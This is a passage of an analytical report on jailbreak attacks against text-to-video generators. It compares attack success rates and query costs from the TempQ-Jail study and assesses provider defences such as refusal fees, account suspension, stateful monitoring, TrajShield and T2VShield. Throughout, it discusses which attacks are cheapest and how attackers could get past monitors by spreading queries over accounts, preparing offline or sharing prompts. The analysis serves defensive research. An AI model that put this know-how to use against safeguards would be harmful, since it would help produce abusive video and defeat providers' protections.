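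The attack submits the prompts in the resulting order until one succeeds or the budget runs out. Unlike SceneSplit, it doesn't revise a prompt or change the order after seeing a result.

### The test and its metrics

The researchers ran CogVideoX-5B themselves, with GPT-4o-mini as a prompt filter that allowed or blocked each prompt. They used no output filter and tested no commercial service. Each clip had 17 frames, or about two seconds, and started from the same noise. Each intent had a budget of ten queries, including refusals.

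They define strict success as a video that gets past the filter, shows harm, matches the original intent and sustains the harm over time. Their main metrics are:

- **TP-ASR@B:** the share of intents with at least one strict success within the first B queries.
- **AUC-TP:** the average of TP-ASR@B over all budgets from one to ten.
- **AvgQ:** the average position of the first strict success, with a failed search recorded as 11.

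AUC-TP and AvgQ measure the same thing. An intent that first succeeds on query q counts as a success at 11 − q of the ten budgets, so AvgQ = 11 − 10 × AUC-TP. For example, TempQ-Jail's AUC-TP of 0.469 gives an AvgQ of 6.3. Its lead on both metrics is therefore only one piece of evidence.

The last column below is calculated from the published results. It is the average number of queries per search, counting each failed search as the ten queries it used, divided by the success rate.

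| Attack | ASR@5 | TP-ASR@5 | ASR@10 | TP-ASR@10 | AvgQ | Queries per strict success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TempQ-Jail | 63.7% | 48.9% | 79.7% | 65.4% | 6.3 | 9.1 |
| DACA | 55.4% | 43.4% | 72.9% | 61.4% | 6.8 | 10.5 |
| T2V-OptJail | 57.1% | 44.3% | 77.1% | 57.1% | 6.8 | 11.1 |
| BSB | 34.3% | 26.6% | 47.1% | 38.6% | 8.4 | 20 |
| SceneSplit | 18.3% | 12.9% | 35.7% | 24.3% | 9.6 | 36 |
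| SPARK | 18.6% | 17.7% | 25.7% | 21.4% | 9.4 | 40 |
| TFM | 19.1% | 13.1% | 27.1% | 20.0% | 9.7 | 45 |

TempQ-Jail needs about 13% fewer queries per strict success than DACA. At $0.70 per query, each strict success would cost $6.38 instead of $7.32. With a budget of one query, T2V-OptJail did slightly better than TempQ-Jail, so the ranking did not help at that budget.

### Where the queries went

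Most failed queries got past the prompt filter. The share that passed but produced a safe video was 72.7% for DACA, 83.7% for SceneSplit, 84.0% for TFM and 88.5% for SPARK. The filter refused none of TFM's prompts, but only 2.2% of TFM's queries were strict successes. TempQ-Jail succeeded on 11.0% of its queries, although the filter refused 12.7% of them.

Probing the prompt filter would therefore have gained these attackers very little. A perfect copy of the filter would have saved TFM no queries. TempQ-Jail could have used one to skip its refused prompts, which would have raised its success rate per query from 11.0% to 12.6%. Skipping them would have saved even less money on a service that doesn't charge for refusals.

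Predicting whether a prompt will produce a safe video would help much more. About 9.6% of DACA's queries were strict successes. If a predictor could identify half of the safe videos in advance, and the attacker skipped those prompts, the success rate would rise to about 15%.

The paper describes its filter as a check on surface wording. A commercial service may refuse far more prompts; DALL·E 3 refused about half in Villa and colleagues' test. A local copy of the filter would be more useful at that rate.

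### Early successes and harder leftovers

If every query had an independent 11.0% chance of success, the success rate would be 44% at five queries and 69% at ten. The actual rates were 48.9% and 65.4%, so successes came earlier than expected and then slowed down.

The first five queries had a success rate equivalent to 12.6% per query. For the intents still unsolved after those, the next five had a rate equivalent to 7.5% per query. A good ranking would produce this drop because it puts the strongest prompts first.

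But DACA doesn't rank prompts in advance, and its rate also fell, from 10.8% to 7.4%. T2V-OptJail's fell from 11.0% to 5.1%. Easy intents succeed early and drop out of the search, so later queries go to harder ones. This probably explains most of the slowdown for TempQ-Jail too.

It also explains why the formula's prediction for five queries is too low. A failed search contributes ten queries to the average, while an easy intent may contribute only one. Hard intents therefore count for more in the 11.0%, which understates the chance of success at the start of a search.

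### Is the predictor worth training?

The predictions seem to matter. Without them, TempQ-Jail's strict success rate fell to 42.0% at five queries and 57.8% at ten, below DACA's rate at both budgets. Mixing several kinds of prompt therefore didn't help by itself.

Dropping the general rewrites and trying the other candidates in random order might have achieved some of the same gain. General rewrites made up 25% of the candidates but only 8% of the top five after ranking, while the other three groups each made up between 26% and 34% of the top five. An attacker could therefore get a similar mix without ranking, though the paper doesn't test this.

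TempQ-Jail did not do best in every category. At five queries, T2V-OptJail did better on gore (41% against 27%), and DACA did better on disturbing content (50% against 38%) and illegal activity (66% against 61%). Using the best existing attack for each of the six categories would have given an average of 51.3%, compared with 50.9% for TempQ-Jail. That average is biased upward because the best attacks were chosen after seeing the results, but this approach needs no neural networks.

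The researchers also had to train the predictor on real results. They used 450 examples from intents outside the test, and AvgQ doesn't include them. Labeling an example for harm and persistence requires the finished clip, so at $0.70 each the training set could cost up to $315. Spread over the 70 test intents, those examples would add 6.4 queries per intent and roughly double the total.

TempQ-Jail's AvgQ is half a query lower than that of the best existing attacks, so it would take about 900 intents to make up for the queries used in training. Measured by queries per strict success, it saves about 1.3 queries compared with DACA and would reach that point after roughly 340 successes, or 510 intents. Either way, the training is not worthwhile for an attacker who wants one video. An attacker working at scale would also need the predictor to stay accurate while the provider updates its model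 and filters.

The same 450 queries could instead have gone to DACA. It failed on 27 of the 70 intents, so the queries would have allowed nearly 17 more attempts at each of the 27. Even if each attempt had only a 1% chance of success, DACA would have solved about four more intents on average. It needed three more to match TempQ-Jail's score at ten queries.

Training the predictor on an open model would avoid the fees, but it would learn which prompts work on that model. Nobody has shown that the same ranking holds on a commercial service.

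### A lead of about three intents

With 70 intents, a lead of 4.6 percentage points amounts to about three intents. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for the standard error of a success rate p measured on n items:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

This gives standard errors of about 6.0 points for TempQ-Jail and 5.9 for T2V-OptJail. Because the samples are separate, the standard error of the difference is √(6.0² + 5.9²), or 8.4 points. The 95% interval for the lead runs from about −12 to +21 points, so the data are compatible with either attack being better.

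These formulas assume a reasonably large sample. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that nominal 95% intervals of this kind contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 test items. For small tests, they recommend methods such as the Wilson interval, which gives 38% to 60% for TempQ-Jail and 33% to 56% for T2V-OptJail.

Both attacks used the same intents, so comparing their results intent by intent would be more precise. If those results had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference would fall to 6.0 points, still larger than the 4.6-point lead. Even then, the test would need more than six times as many intents for that lead to reach the usual threshold for significance.

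Repeated runs may have reduced the error further. Every success rate in the main table matches a multiple of 1/350 after rounding, which suggests that the researchers averaged five runs over the 70 intents. That would reduce the random noise in the ranking, but the sample would still contain only 70 different intents. In Miller's example, where difficulty is evenly spread, five runs would cut the standard error by about a third.

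*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) puts the standard error at one to two points, even for an evaluation with only 164 questions, when researchers both pair the results and average repeated answers. TempQ-Jail's lead might therefore prove real in a paired analysis, but its own paper reports neither error bars nor results for individual intents. Its leads of 22 points or more over the four weaker attacks are much harder to attribute to chance.

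### Why BSB needs 2.46 queries in one paper and 8.4 in another

In tests by Peng and colleagues, BSB averaged 2.46 video queries on Veo 3.1. TempQ-Jail reports an AvgQ of 8.4 for BSB, but the two studies measured different things.

| | BSB's own test | TempQ-Jail's test of BSB |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Veo 3.1 with Google's filters | CogVideoX-5B with a text filter |
| Success | Harmful video | Harmful video that matches the intent and sustains the harm |
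| Refused prompts | Not clear whether they count | Each counts as one query |
| Failed searches | Not clear whether they count | Each counts as 11 queries |
| Feedback | Clips guide the next stage | No revision after a result |
| Average queries | 2.46 | 8.4 |

How failed searches are counted could alone explain much of the gap. Leaving them out of TempQ-Jail's test cuts BSB's average from 8.4 to 4.2. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of repeated attacks on language models, reports yet another measure, the median over intents with at least one success. Any average that leaves out failures can make an attack look efficient because the attack never succeeds on the hard intents.

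BSB also depends on feedback. In its own test, its average more than doubled without video checks during the search. TempQ-Jail's test allowed no such checks because it fixed the sequence of prompts for every attack. This made the comparison more uniform, but it did not test BSB as designed.

The stricter definition of success had a smaller effect. At ten queries, BSB scored 47.1% under the ordinary definition and 38.6% under the strict one. However, even TempQ-Jail's ordinary definition requires the video to match the intent, and BSB's own test did not require this.

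The target model probably hurt BSB and SceneSplit most, because its two-second clips leave little room for either method. BSB relies on the model to fill in an event between two moments, and SceneSplit divides a story into two to five scenes. The loss of feedback can't explain SceneSplit's whole drop. With five fresh attempts and no feedback, it succeeded on 46.4% of intents on Veo 2, but on only 18.3% in TempQ-Jail's test.

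The ranking of BSB and DACA reversed when the test changed. In Peng and colleagues' tests on four commercial services, BSB succeeded 60% to 70% of the time and DACA 17% to 21%. In TempQ-Jail's test, DACA had a 72.9% success rate at ten queries, compared with 47.1% for BSB. An attacker choosing between the two for a commercial service should give more weight to the commercial results.

Language-model studies have found similar reversals. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, compared an attack that rewrites prompts with one that uses a fictional scenario. The rewriting attack led by 32 points when it could generate up to 25 responses and the fictional-scenario attack only one, but it trailed by 50 points when each could generate up to five. The change also reduced the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the budget may not explain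 the whole reversal.

Even when every attack gets the same budget, their ranking can also depend on its size. Feng and colleagues found that, against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to a prompt worked less often than a more sophisticated attack on the first attempt, but overtook it by 15 attempts. In TempQ-Jail's test, T2V-OptJail was slightly ahead of DACA at five queries and behind it at ten under the strict definition.

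### What a comparable report should disclose

A query count is useful only if readers can tell what it includes. A report should state whether refusals count, how many queries a failed search adds to the average, and how many queries were used for training, calibration or choosing settings. It should also give the success rate at each budget, the model version, the clip length, the filters, and how feedback was used.

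Readers also need to know how reliable the judge is. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, recommend reporting judge errors separately for each target and attack. If α is the true success rate, the measured rate for a single attempt will on average be

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. In their example, two systems have the same true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on both. One still appears to have a rate of 60% and the other 46%, because the judge makes different kinds of error on each.

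Repeated attempts make a false positive more likely. If a judge mistook 2% of failed clips for successes, and its errors were independent, an attack that never worked would score 18% at ten queries, close to TFM's strict score of 20.0%. TempQ-Jail's judge may be much more accurate, but the paper doesn't name the judge or report its error rate.

A comparison should also include unmodified prompts with the same query budget. Chouldechova and colleagues submitted harmful requests to a small Llama model 50 times each, without any jailbreak, and got at least one response judged harmful for 83% of them. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model, with a similar judge. TempQ-Jail's main comparison has no such baseline. Its starting noise is also fixed, so resubmitting a prompt always produces the same clip.

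Finally, a report should show how much the result depends on the attack's settings. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a language-model attack that succeeded 81% of the time at its best setting, about five times its average over 36 settings. An attacker who has to find the best setting on a paid video service would use up part of the budget before starting the search.

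## Can providers raise the cost for attackers but not for ordinary users?

Providers can raise costs much more for attackers than for honest users by charging for every query instead of every delivered clip, because filters refuse attackers' prompts far more often. The attacker in the earlier billing example would pay ten times as much per clip, while an honest user who has one request in twenty refused would pay about 5% more. But such charges mostly affect long searches, and the most efficient attacks need only a few queries, so better filters would probably do more to stop them.

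### When some queries cost more than others

A refused prompt may cost an attacker little in fees but bring the account closer to suspension. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, therefore count flagged queries separately:

total cost = (flagged queries × penalty) + (other queries × ordinary cost).

One paper on attacks on image classifiers uses the social network X as an example. X suspends an account after about five to ten violations. If the limit is ten and half of an attacker's posts trigger the filter, the account lasts about 20 posts. In general, an account lasts about V/f queries, where V is the number of violations the provider allows and f is the share of queries it flags.

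Queries that break no rules can still use up accounts. In another of their examples, an attack makes 100 flagged posts and a million others. The violations use up 10 accounts, while X's limit of 2,400 posts a day uses up about 400 if the attacker opens a new account whenever one reaches the limit.

The table applies the 20-query account to video and shows how long each search would take at ten requests a day. That is Google's limit for Veo on its lowest paid tier, according to a reply to Henry_Winchester in *Tier 1 Quota AI Studio*, a thread on Google's developer forum.

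| Search | Queries | Accounts used | Days on one account |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSB, average for one intent | 2.46 | 1 | 1 |
| SceneSplit, maximum for one intent | 15 | 1 | 2 |
| T2V-OptJail, maximum for one intent | 120 | 6 | 12 |
| 20 attempts at each of 689 benchmark prompts | 13,780 | 689 | 1,378 |

Both limits would severely hinder someone who wants to run the whole benchmark, but they would hardly affect an attacker who wants one video and uses BSB.

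A fixed limit on violations would eventually catch honest users too. In its worst category, OpenAI's output filter blocked 5.4% of harmless material. At that rate, an honest user would reach ten refusals after about 185 requests. A provider can avoid this by looking at the share of requests refused instead of the number, since refusal rates of 5% and 50% are easy to tell apart after a few dozen requests.

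### Charging for refusals

Providers differ on whether they charge for refused requests. Under its *Content Moderation* policy, Vidu refunds credits after a refusal. Under its *Content Moderation System*, Runway charges as much for a refused generation as for a successful one, although an earlier version of the policy offered refunds. According to its *Pricing*, xAI also charges for generations that break its rules. In its Responses API, which is mainly for text, it charges $0.05 for each violation it catches before generation.

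If a video service copied that fee, 1,000 refused prompts would cost $50, compared with about a dollar for the text processing alone. An honest user with a 5% refusal rate would pay an extra quarter of a cent per request on average. The fee is a good way to make probing the prompt filter more expensive, but it has no effect on an attack like TFM, whose prompts all passed the filter in *TempQ-Jail*'s test.

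Wrongful refusals tend to cluster around particular subjects, so some customers get more of them than the average suggests. *Veo 3.1 audio-safety false positives are burning a huge share* describes three refusals in a row for one scene in a user's historical animation. Google didn't charge for them, but if it had, a clip that succeeded on the fourth attempt would have cost four times the normal price.

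Customers may also think it unfair to pay for a refusal when the service has done almost no work. In *Credits charged for pre-compute moderation blocks?*, a Sora user complains of losing several credits to refusals that came back almost immediately. A small fee, closer to xAI's $0.05 than to the price of a clip, would limit how much a customer loses to a wrongful refusal and still make thousands of refusals expensive for an attacker.

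### Hiding the reason and delaying the answer

Runway's *Task Failures* lists codes that distinguish between the input and output filters and usually identify the input that caused the refusal. A provider could replace these codes, and support codes like Google Cloud's, with one generic error, so an attacker would have to guess what to change.

SceneSplit gives a rough idea of how much removing error codes would help. With five attempts, rewriting the most influential scene instead of a random one raised its success rate by about six percentage points. The attack identified that scene from the clip, not from an error code, and an attacker would still receive clips if providers removed the codes.

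Hiding the reason for a refusal would hurt honest users more than attackers. The Veo customer removed details of a crowd, then any language about hardship, then everyone except the main character, and got the same message each time. The customer eventually suspected the composition of the shot but had no way to check. Hiding the reason seems a poor choice when it causes this much guessing and hinders attackers only modestly.

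An attacker could still tell from the response time which filter had refused a prompt, unless the provider delayed early refusals until a clip would have been ready. With a three-minute delay, 1,000 prompts sent one at a time would take 50 hours. An attacker who sent 50 a minute without waiting for answers would finish in 23 minutes instead of 20. The delay therefore mainly slows attackers who need each answer before writing the next prompt. An honest user who was wrongly refused three times would wait nine minutes in total.

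A delay can also depend on the user's behaviour. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022) describes a defence against people who copy a model by querying it. The user's computer must solve a puzzle before it receives an answer, and the puzzles get harder as the user extracts more information. Querying took less than twice as much computation for legitimate users and up to 100 times as much for attackers. The same approach might work against someone mapping a prompt filter, but an attacker who prepares the attack elsewhere and sends only three prompts would probably get only easy puzzles.

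### Suspensions and identity checks

Runway and Vidu both warn that too many refused requests can lead to suspension, but neither gives a number. Resubmitting the same material is also risky. Customers who think a block is wrong can send feedback, but Runway's support staff cannot override the block. A suspended customer can appeal.

Suspending an attacker's account costs them only the price of a new one. Researchers who followed four sellers of phone verification for a year found that a throwaway number typically cost less than 30 cents (The Star, *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers*, 2025). If a new account cost $0.30 and lasted 20 queries, suspension would add 1.5 cents to the cost of each query. A paid video account also needs a payment method, so the real cost is probably higher.

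Stronger identity checks could make replacement accounts more expensive. The University of Cambridge, which publishes an index of fake-account prices, reports that verification is cheap in the United States and Britain but expensive in Japan and Australia, because of SIM costs and photo ID rules. If each replacement account cost $40, the invented figure used earlier, and lasted 20 queries, it would add $2 to each query, nearly three times the price of a $0.70 clip.

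When a service verifies identity, an honest user goes through the check once, while an attacker needs a new identity after every suspension. But everyone must submit personal documents, including people whose prompts the service never refuses. A wrongful suspension is also more serious, because the user can't open another account.

Suspensions are a particular problem for a company that builds apps on a video service, because its customers' prompts count against its account. Runway advises developers to screen requests before sending them. Attackers can screen their requests too, and BSB already does so with a local moderation model.

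### Limiting new accounts

Google limits how much new customers can spend as well as how many requests they can make. An account on its lowest paid tier can spend up to $10 in any ten minutes, enough for 14 ten-second clips on Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash. To reach the next tier, where the limit is $200, the customer must have paid Google $100 and waited at least three days after the first payment.

An attacker who makes one clip every three minutes spends about $2.33 in ten minutes and never reaches the lower limit. T2V-OptJail makes six clips per round, which would cost about $14 in the same time, so the limit would slow it by about 30%. The $100 buys clips, so it isn't a penalty, but an attacker who loses the account has to build up the payment record again.

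The limit of ten Veo requests a day is much stricter. It is also harsher on honest users, because refusals count towards it. The Veo customer's three refusals used up 30% of a day's allowance, and a single episode of the series normally needed five clips. If Google stopped counting refusals, attackers could probe the filter without using up their allowance. A separate, more generous allowance for refused requests would be fairer.

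Other providers allow far more. xAI's *Rate Limits* lists ten video requests per second even for customers who have spent nothing.

### Watching for a search

Most filters check one query at a time. Stateful monitoring records recent queries and looks for groups of similar ones, which may mean that someone is searching for a way past the filter.

Stateful detection comes from image classification, where an attacker may submit thousands of slightly different versions of a picture until the classifier mislabels it. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, trained a neural network to turn similar pictures into similar lists of numbers. Their monitor stores these lists for each user. When a user submits a new picture, the monitor averages the distances between its list and the closest lists stored for that user, and reports an attack if the average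 falls below a threshold.

The provider can ban a user immediately or after a random number of further queries. The random delay makes it harder for an attacker to work out which query triggered the ban.

Chen and colleagues measured success by how many accounts an attacker would lose before the attack worked, so the monitor's value depends on the price of an account. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, mention a similar defence against model theft that forced attackers to create as many as 65 accounts. That many accounts would cost $19.50 at $0.30 each and $2,600 at $40 each.

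False alarms are a serious problem. Chen and colleagues set their threshold so that 0.1% of unrelated pictures would trigger it, and noted that a real service might need a lower rate. Even at that rate, a customer who made 20 clips a day would set off a false alarm about once every 50 days. Hooda and colleagues proved, for a broad class of monitors, that reducing false alarms also lowers the limit on how many attack queries the monitor can detect. The limit falls further when the attacker's queries differ more from one another.

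A newer system also checks whether the classifier's scores follow a pattern over time, as they do when each query depends on earlier answers. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) reports that the system detected every attack tested, with a false-positive rate of at most 6%, compared with 42% for an earlier system. If one account in 1,000 belonged to an attacker and these rates applied to accounts, the new system could still flag about 60 honest users for every attacker.

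Detecting attackers by the similarity of their queries is difficult because ordinary users may also send similar material, such as stills from a surveillance camera, and attackers can spread their queries over several accounts. Telling the two apart is even harder for video services, because a filmmaker trying different versions of a shot produces much the same record as an attacker revising a prompt. The provider would have to check whether the prompts were harmful as a group as well as whether they were similar.

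A monitor also can't detect work done outside the service, such as BSB's text search or DIVA's screening of opening frames. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect attacks prepared entirely offline, and suggest combining it with a defence against such attacks.

A monitor that checks for similar prompts has little to compare when a search is short. A search with 120 queries produces 7,140 pairs of prompts, while one with three queries produces only three. High prices may make this worse by encouraging attackers to move more of their search to surrogate models. Monitoring is therefore more useful against someone who sends hundreds of cheap prompts to map a filter than against someone who buys three clips.

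Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) found in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* that monitors that group similar language model queries stopped existing attacks, but that attackers who adapted could defeat the monitors.

### A higher price or a better filter?

An attacker who pays c per clip and succeeds with probability p spends an average of c/p per success, so cutting p tenfold has the same effect on that spend as raising the price tenfold. If a clip costs $0.70 and has a 20% chance of success, either change raises the average from $3.50 to $35.

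The price rise makes every clip cost honest users $7, while the better filter leaves the price at $0.70. Even if the filter wrongly refused one honest request in ten and the service charged for refusals, a delivered clip would cost $0.78 on average.

Attackers can't get around a price rise by rewording their prompts. But the rise has to cover low-resolution drafts as well, or attackers will do most of their testing at low resolution. In tests without a defence, Liang and colleagues found almost the same attack success rate at 144p (52.4%) as at 480p (53.1%), though the same prompts may not have worked at both resolutions. Filmmakers also rely on cheap drafts, so they would pay more for them too.

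### What two defences achieved

*TrajShield* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that rewrites risky prompts before the service generates a video. A language model separates the scene from the action and predicts how the action will begin, develop and end. It rates the risk at each stage and rewrites the action from the first stage that exceeds a threshold. If no stage exceeds the threshold, the prompt goes through unchanged.

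T2VShield, the defence by Liang and colleagues, also rewrites prompts, using examples of safe and harmful videos as a guide. It then checks the finished video as a whole, in segments of about 15 frames and in segments of about five. An image classifier examines the frames, and another model checks a written description of them. The defence blocks the video if any segment fails.

The table shows attack success rates with and without each defence. The last column shows how many times more an attacker would spend per success, assuming every attempt has the average chance of working.

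| Defence | Target | Without defence | With defence | Increase in attacker's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrajShield | Sora 2 | 90.7% | 20.9% | 4.3 times |
| TrajShield | Veo 3.1 | 70.3% | 16.0% | 4.4 times |
| TrajShield | Kling 2.1 | 51.4% | 17.6% | 2.9 times |
| T2VShield | Kling | 75.5% | 9.1% | 8.3 times |
| T2VShield | Pika | 31.3% | 14.7% | 2.1 times |
| T2VShield | Luma | 28.7% | 14.2% | 2.0 times |
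| T2VShield | Open-Sora | 52.9% | 17.2% | 3.1 times |

TrajShield lowered the average attack success rate from 70.2% to 17.8% across the six services that Zou and colleagues tested. At $0.70 per clip, this would raise an attacker's average spending per success from $1.00 to $3.94.

Some of the starting rates are surprisingly high. TrajShield's is 90.7% on Sora 2, where Peng and colleagues measured 32.7% for the benchmark's own prompts. T2VShield's is 75.5% on Kling, where Liu and colleagues measured 29.3%. Different prompts and model versions may explain the gaps, but the largest reductions may not carry over to a service that already blocks more.

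TrajShield and T2VShield both had little measured effect on videos generated from 300 harmless prompts describing everyday activities. With TrajShield, the score for how well the video matched the prompt fell from 0.717 to 0.701 on Veo and hardly changed on Pixverse or Sora 2. T2VShield left video quality on Open-Sora almost unchanged. T2VShield also added about 17 seconds of processing per clip on an H100, which would cost 1.4 cents at a GPU price of $3 an hour.

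Stronger protection can degrade ordinary users' results much more. When Liang and colleagues retrained CogVideoX to respond to harmful prompts with a warning, the attack success rate fell to zero. But the score for how well videos matched harmless prompts fell by about half, from 0.299 to 0.145.

Everyday activities are also an easy test for TrajShield, and Zou and colleagues don't report how often it rewrites legitimate prompts about fights, wars or crimes. One of their example risky prompts describes a heated argument in a parking lot, which TrajShield may rewrite so that the men don't touch each other. A director who wanted a scuffle would get a different scene and probably have to pay for it.

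The same feature makes a search more expensive. A service that bills only for delivered clips charges nothing for a refusal, but it charges full price for a harmless clip made from a rewritten prompt. In the earlier billing example, the service delivered one clip for every ten queries. If it rewrote the other nine prompts and delivered those clips too, the average cost per query would rise from $0.07 to $0.70.

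Neither paper tests an attacker who adapts to the defence. Zou and colleagues tested TrajShield against several existing attacks, including SceneSplit and SPARK, and success rates fell to between about 6% and 21%. But those attacks weren't designed to beat TrajShield. Liang and colleagues used a fixed set of prompts.

Both defences rely on a language model to predict where a prompt is likely to lead, so an attacker can look for prompts that it misjudges. With TrajShield in place, the attack success rate for gore on Kling ranged from 16% to 42%, depending on which of five language models rewrote the prompts. If attackers adapted to TrajShield and raised their average success rate from 17.8% to 35.5%, each success would cost them only twice as much as without the defence, instead of four times as much.

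## Does a high price stop determined attackers or only delay them?

A high price mostly delays determined attackers. At the success rates in one laboratory test, a harmful clip would cost between about $6 and $32, which is unlikely to stop anyone who has already decided to make one. Price is better at discouraging casual users and limiting how many clips one person can afford, but these effects weaken when attackers share prompts or switch to an open-weight model.

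### What one success costs

If each query costs c and succeeds with probability p, a success costs c/p on average. In *TempQ-Jail*'s tests, the best attack succeeded on 11.0% of its queries and the worst on 2.2%.

| | 11.0% per query | 2.2% per query |
|---|---|---|
| Average queries per success | 9 | 45 |
| Average cost at $0.70 a clip | $6 | $32 |
| Average cost at $4.00 a clip | $36 | $182 |
| Queries for a 95% chance of success | 26 | 135 |
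| Cost of those queries at $0.70 a clip | $18 | $95 |

These rates come from an open model behind a text filter, so they show the scale of the cost but don't predict what an attacker would spend on a commercial service. The calculation also assumes that every intent is equally difficult and that the attacker pays for refused requests.

An attacker willing to spend W on one clip gives up when c/p exceeds W, so a provider would have to charge more than pW per clip to stop that attacker. If W is $500 and p is 11.0%, the price would have to be above $55, about 79 times the price of a ten-second Omni clip. If p is 2.2%, it would have to be above $11, and few honest customers would pay either price.

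Some attackers may pay nothing. RCTV, a website that compares video tools, lists a free allowance of ten Veo clips a month. At a success rate of 11.0% per query, ten attempts would give a 69% chance of at least one success.

### What a price does prevent

Misuse can grow very quickly when requests are free. In January 2026, users of the social network X asked its AI tool, Grok, to sexualise other people's photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok generated about three million sexualised images (Gilmour, 2026, *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month, according to research*). At Google's price of $0.067 per image, these would have cost about $200,000, and the same number of ten-second clips would have cost $2.1 million.

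If many users had split the image bill, it would have come to only seven cents per picture. Having to enter a payment card linked to a real name would probably have deterred more people than the price.

As a safeguard, X limited Grok's image tool to paying subscribers, which the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, called "not a solution", according to Daily Sabah's *UK's Ofcom probes X over Grok's sexualized AI images*. Within about a week, X also announced technical measures to stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. These applied to paying users too, but only in places where such images are illegal, according to Crowell & Moring's *UK regulators move to curb AI nudification tools*. The technical measures followed so quickly that it's hard to tell how much the subscription requirement achieved by itself.

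A subscription is a poor test of the case for per-clip pricing because subscribers pay nothing extra for each request until they reach a usage limit. Per-clip pricing limits bulk production much better because every clip adds to the bill.

Slow generation gives the provider some time to act, but not much. *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator* gives average generation times from 39 seconds for Vidu Q2 to 448 seconds for the discontinued Sora 2 Pro. Nine attempts in sequence would take about six minutes at the faster speed and 67 minutes at the slower one. Forty-five attempts would take between about half an hour and five and a half hours.

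A daily limit delays the attacker more than rendering does. At ten requests a day, 45 queries take five days, which gives a provider that monitors refusals enough time to review an account with dozens of them.

### Finding a prompt once and using it many times

The calculation so far assumes that the attacker starts a new search for every clip. In practice, a prompt that worked once may work again. Suppose the attacker uses it to make R harmful clips before it stops working, and each reuse succeeds with probability r. The search costs c/p, which the attacker spreads over R clips, and making each clip costs another c/r on average. The cost per clip is therefore

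c/(pR) + c/r.

The table uses the lower success rate, 2.2%, and a price of $0.70. It sets r at 70%, roughly the rate at which reused prompts passed image-based filters when Yang and colleagues tested image generators. It also assumes that each person makes 20 harmful clips a day, which is an invented figure.

| Use of the prompt before it stops working | R | Search cost per clip | Total per clip |
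|---|---|---|---|
| One person, one clip | 1 | $31.82 | $32.82 |
| One person, one day | 20 | $1.59 | $2.59 |
| One person, 30 days | 600 | $0.05 | $1.05 |
| 100 people, one day | 2,000 | $0.02 | $1.02 |

Sharing a prompt cuts the search cost per clip to almost nothing, even if the provider blocks the prompt after a day. To keep that cost above $10 when 100 people share a prompt, the provider would have to block it after three clips, which would take about two minutes at 2,000 clips a day.

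Fast patching works better against an attacker who keeps a prompt private, but the provider may take longer to notice that attacker. A shared prompt is easier to find because the provider can read the forums where attackers post it and will see many accounts submitting the same text.

Blocking one prompt also has a limited effect, since at best the attacker has to start another $32 search. A patch that also blocks similar prompts makes that search more expensive.

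Reusing a prompt only produces variations of one scene, so the table understates the cost for someone who wants 600 different scenes. That attacker needs a method that works across many intents, like SceneSplit's library of strategies.

### How long does a jailbreak keep working?

No one seems to have published a study that tracks the same jailbreaks on a video service over time. The closest evidence comes from tests of old methods and prompts on newer services.

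DACA, a 2023 attack, still worked on some prompts when Peng and colleagues tested it. But it did worse than the benchmark's own prompts, so the results don't show that disguising the prompts still helped.

Miao and colleagues presented the benchmark prompts in 2024, so providers had ample time to add them to a filter, yet about a third worked in 2026. Either providers hadn't used the list or their filters didn't cover it well. That third isn't a survival rate, though, because some of those prompts may have failed on the weaker models of 2024 and started working only when the models improved.

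A simple way to measure how long attack prompts keep working would be to submit 100 working prompts every week for a year and record when each one stopped working. At $0.70 per clip, this would cost $3,640 for one service. Generating four clips per prompt each week, to distinguish a patch from a failure caused by the random starting noise, would raise the cost to $14,560. The provider might also replace or close the service before the year ended. For example, nobody can repeat the published Sora tests because OpenAI has closed the service.

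### One clip, thousands of clips or one particular person

Money hardly limits an attacker who wants a single clip. At the 11.0% success rate, doubling the $0.70 price would add only about $6 to the average cost of a success. The main constraint is whether any prompt will work for the attacker's intent. Even the best attack in *TempQ-Jail*'s test did not succeed within ten queries on about a third of intents.

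Accounts are the tighter constraint for an attacker who wants 5,000 different clips. At a success rate of 11.0% per query, the attacker needs about 45,000 queries, which cost $32,000. If the provider suspends each account after 20 queries, the attacker also needs about 2,300 accounts. These would cost less than $700 at $0.30 each but about $91,000 at $40 each. Identity checks and monitoring can therefore cost a bulk producer more than the queries do.

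An attacker who targets a specific real person needs a recognisable likeness. This is difficult to get from text alone, even for celebrities, as BSB's low success rates on public figures showed. It is harder still for a private person, because the model has probably never learned that person's face. In that case the attacker has to upload a picture, so the service can refuse the request before it generates anything.

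Services already restrict depictions of real people enough to affect ordinary work. In an October 2026 SuperCLUE ranking of models that turn pictures into video, Seedance 2.5, Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash and PixVerse V6 scored zero on some tasks because of limits on clip length, content or the depiction of real people. Restrictions on depicting real people protect a private individual better than a higher price does, but only on services that choose to have them.

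### Switching to an open-weight model

An attacker who runs an open-weight model has no provider's filter to get past, no account to lose and no patch to fear. The disadvantages used to include much worse video. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* gave the best open-weight model a score of 976 and the best closed one 1,211. The scores come from blind votes between pairs of clips. On the standard Elo formula, a model that is d points behind should win a share of votes equal to

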